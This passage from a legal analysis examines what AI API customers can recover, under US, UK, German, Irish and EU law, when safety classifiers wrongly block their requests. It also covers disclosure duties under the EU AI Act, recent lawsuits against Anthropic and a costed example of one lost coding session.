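California also refuses to enforce clauses that protect a company from liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court struck down limits on damages for wilful injury but left businesses free to limit what they owe for an ordinary breach of contract. A lost coding session would almost certainly count as an ordinary breach, so the ruling makes it harder for a customer to get around the liability cap by pointing out that the safety margin is deliberate.

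Texas law governs SpaceXSI's contracts, and it doesn't impose a general duty of good faith on ordinary business contracts. Customers might instead challenge the 5-cent fee for blocked requests. Texas courts won't enforce a fixed charge for breaking a contract if it is a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of the harm. SpaceXSI could argue that the fee is a price for using the system, or that 5 cents is a fair estimate of the cost of handling a bad request. A customer is unlikely to sue over one fee, but a company with 100,000 mistakenly blocked requests would have paid $5,000.

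#### The United Kingdom and the EU

The UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 would suit these disputes well. When a business deals on a supplier's standard terms, the Act applies a test of reasonableness to terms that limit the supplier's liability or let it provide something substantially different from what the customer reasonably expected, or nothing at all. A switch to a weaker model could count as providing something substantially different, and an empty answer could count as providing nothing.

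However, Anthropic's contracts with British customers use Irish law. The 1977 Act overrides a choice of foreign law between businesses only if the supplier imposed it wholly or mainly to avoid the Act. Anthropic supplies these customers through an Irish company, so it has an ordinary reason for choosing Irish law. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also used Irish law for British customers, although it named a US company as the supplier. That makes the choice a little easier to question, but it doesn't show that OpenAI meant to avoid British law.

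Germany regulates standard terms between businesses unusually strictly. Under section 307 of its Civil Code, a standard term is void if it unreasonably disadvantages the other side. German courts generally don't let a company use standard terms to escape liability for gross negligence or to make its main obligation meaningless. A clause that freed a provider from any duty to answer requests would be open to challenge. In 2025, Germany's coalition government planned a reform that would relax these rules for contracts between large companies.

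The choice of Irish law is an obstacle here too, because it displaces the German control. EU rules would preserve that control only if everything else about the contract were German, but the supplier is Irish. A German company that bought the same model from a German reseller under German law would be better placed.

Irish law gives these customers little protection. It implies a duty to supply services with due skill and care, but a contract between businesses can exclude that duty, as Anthropic's disclaimer appears to do. Irish courts also recognise no general duty of good faith in commercial contracts. A European business may therefore have weaker protection than it would expect under its own country's law.

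### What providers must disclose

#### The EU AI Act

Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act has required companies that supply general-purpose models to give businesses that build AI systems on them enough information to understand the models' "capabilities and limitations". Annex XII lists the minimum information required, such as the model's intended tasks, the acceptable-use policy, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the technical means of integration. The list doesn't include block rates, classifier accuracy or charges for refused requests.

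A software company could argue that it can't understand Fable's limitations without knowing how often the biology classifier will stop its product. The provider might answer that the duty concerns the model, and that the classifier is a separate system around it. That distinction is technically tidy but not very convincing when the customer can reach the model only through the classifier. The argument would fail for a safeguard that changed the model's own behaviour, as the hidden limits on Fable 5 were meant to do.

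Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Signatories agree to answer requests for further information that a business needs to understand the model, normally within 14 days. A company building a tool for toxicologists could ask what share of toxicology requests is blocked. The provider could still refuse if it thought the figure was confidential or unnecessary.

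The Act doesn't give customers a refund for poor disclosure. They can complain to the European Commission, which could fine model providers from August 2026 under the Act's timetable. The disclosure duty protects only businesses that put the model into their own AI system, so a company whose programmers merely use Claude Code may not qualify.

#### The Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service that restricts a user's content or account to give reasons, including the facts it relied on, the rule involved, and whether it used automated tools. Such a statement would be far more informative than the null explanation some customers get from Anthropic.

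But the duty applies only to hosting, which means storing information at the user's request. An ordinary API request doesn't much resemble hosting, because the provider processes the text and returns something new. The case for applying the duty is stronger if a customer has asked OpenAI to store its files or conversation history. Even then, the duty applies only if the provider acted because the customer's own information was illegal or broke its terms. A block may meet neither condition if a classifier stopped the model's output or a harmless request inside the safety margin.

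An account suspension is the most likely case in which an API customer could demand reasons under Article 17. Whether the article also covers a single blocked request is an open question, but in most cases it probably doesn't.

### Lawsuits over AI service

The most closely related lawsuits are about usage limits and service quality. On 14 June 2026, a subscriber filed a proposed class action against Anthropic in a federal court in Northern California, according to Daily Journal's *Anthropic sued over claims about premium AI subscription limits* (2026). The subscriber, Karl Kahn, alleges that the $100 and $200 monthly plans provide far less than the advertised "5x" and "20x" usage. Kahn wants refunds for subscribers, and Anthropic declined to comment, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max*.

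A second proposed class action, by Isabelo Pascual, concerns a period in March and April when Claude Code worked less well and used up customers' allowances faster. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026) reported in August that Pascual accuses Anthropic of charging full price for a reduced service. Anthropic had acknowledged technical problems in that period and later reset and raised its limits.

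Both complaints were new when the press reported them, and no court had tested the allegations. They could still matter for blocked requests. If a court accepted that subscribers can recover part of their fee when a model works badly, customers moved to a weaker model by a safety check could make a similar claim. Kahn's claim may be less useful to them because it relies partly on specific advertised multiples, and no provider advertises that it will answer every request. His claim also relies on California's unfair competition law, according to *Man Claims Anthropic’s Upgraded Subscriptions Don’t Provide Advertised Access* (Mealey's, 2026).

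No regulator appears to have acted over charges for mistaken safety blocks either. That is weak evidence that the charges are lawful, because most individual losses are too small to sue over, and Anthropic and OpenAI both require business disputes to go to arbitration, which is usually private.

### A business with one wrongly blocked session

Suppose a company in Chicago runs the coding session described earlier through Anthropic's API. A mistaken mid-stream block stops the session at step 61, and the company restarts the whole task.

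| Loss | Amount | The company's position |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for the blocked attempt | $0.20 | Anthropic's billing rules allow the charge, but the help page supports an argument against it |
| Repeating 60 steps | $5.18 | Recoverable only if Anthropic broke a promise |
| Programmer's time | $20.00 | Also needs a broken promise, and Anthropic could call it an excluded indirect loss |

Clear written terms generally bind businesses, even those that didn't negotiate them. Here the terms make the company responsible for its fees and don't guarantee uninterrupted service. Even if the company proved that the request was harmless and the classifier was wrong, it would still have to show that Anthropic had promised not to make such mistakes.

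The liability cap would hardly matter. If the company ran 20,000 such sessions a year and 5% of them ended like this, it would lose $25,380. It would have paid Anthropic more than $100,000 that year, so the whole loss would fit under the cap. The lack of a promise and the exclusion of indirect losses would be much bigger obstacles to the claim.

The company would also have to notify Anthropic, wait up to 45 days for an informal settlement, and then go to an arbitrator in San Francisco. It couldn't join other customers in a class action, and few companies would go through this alone for $25.38. OpenAI's 2025 agreement lets customers take individual claims to small claims court, which is more realistic but still a lot of effort for one session.

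The company would have a stronger case if Anthropic had charged it for a block that Anthropic's documentation listed as free. The company could then ask for a billing correction without having to prove that the request was harmless or that anyone had acted in bad faith. A customer should therefore check the refusal category and the date before arguing about fairness.

A customer with enough bargaining power can avoid much of this uncertainty by getting a promise in writing. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a signed order form overrides the standard terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which also override the main agreement, have no rule on refused API requests, so an order form could add one. It might waive the charge for confirmed mistakes and give a fixed credit for each lost session. Small customers usually can't get such terms, and they are the least able to afford a dispute.
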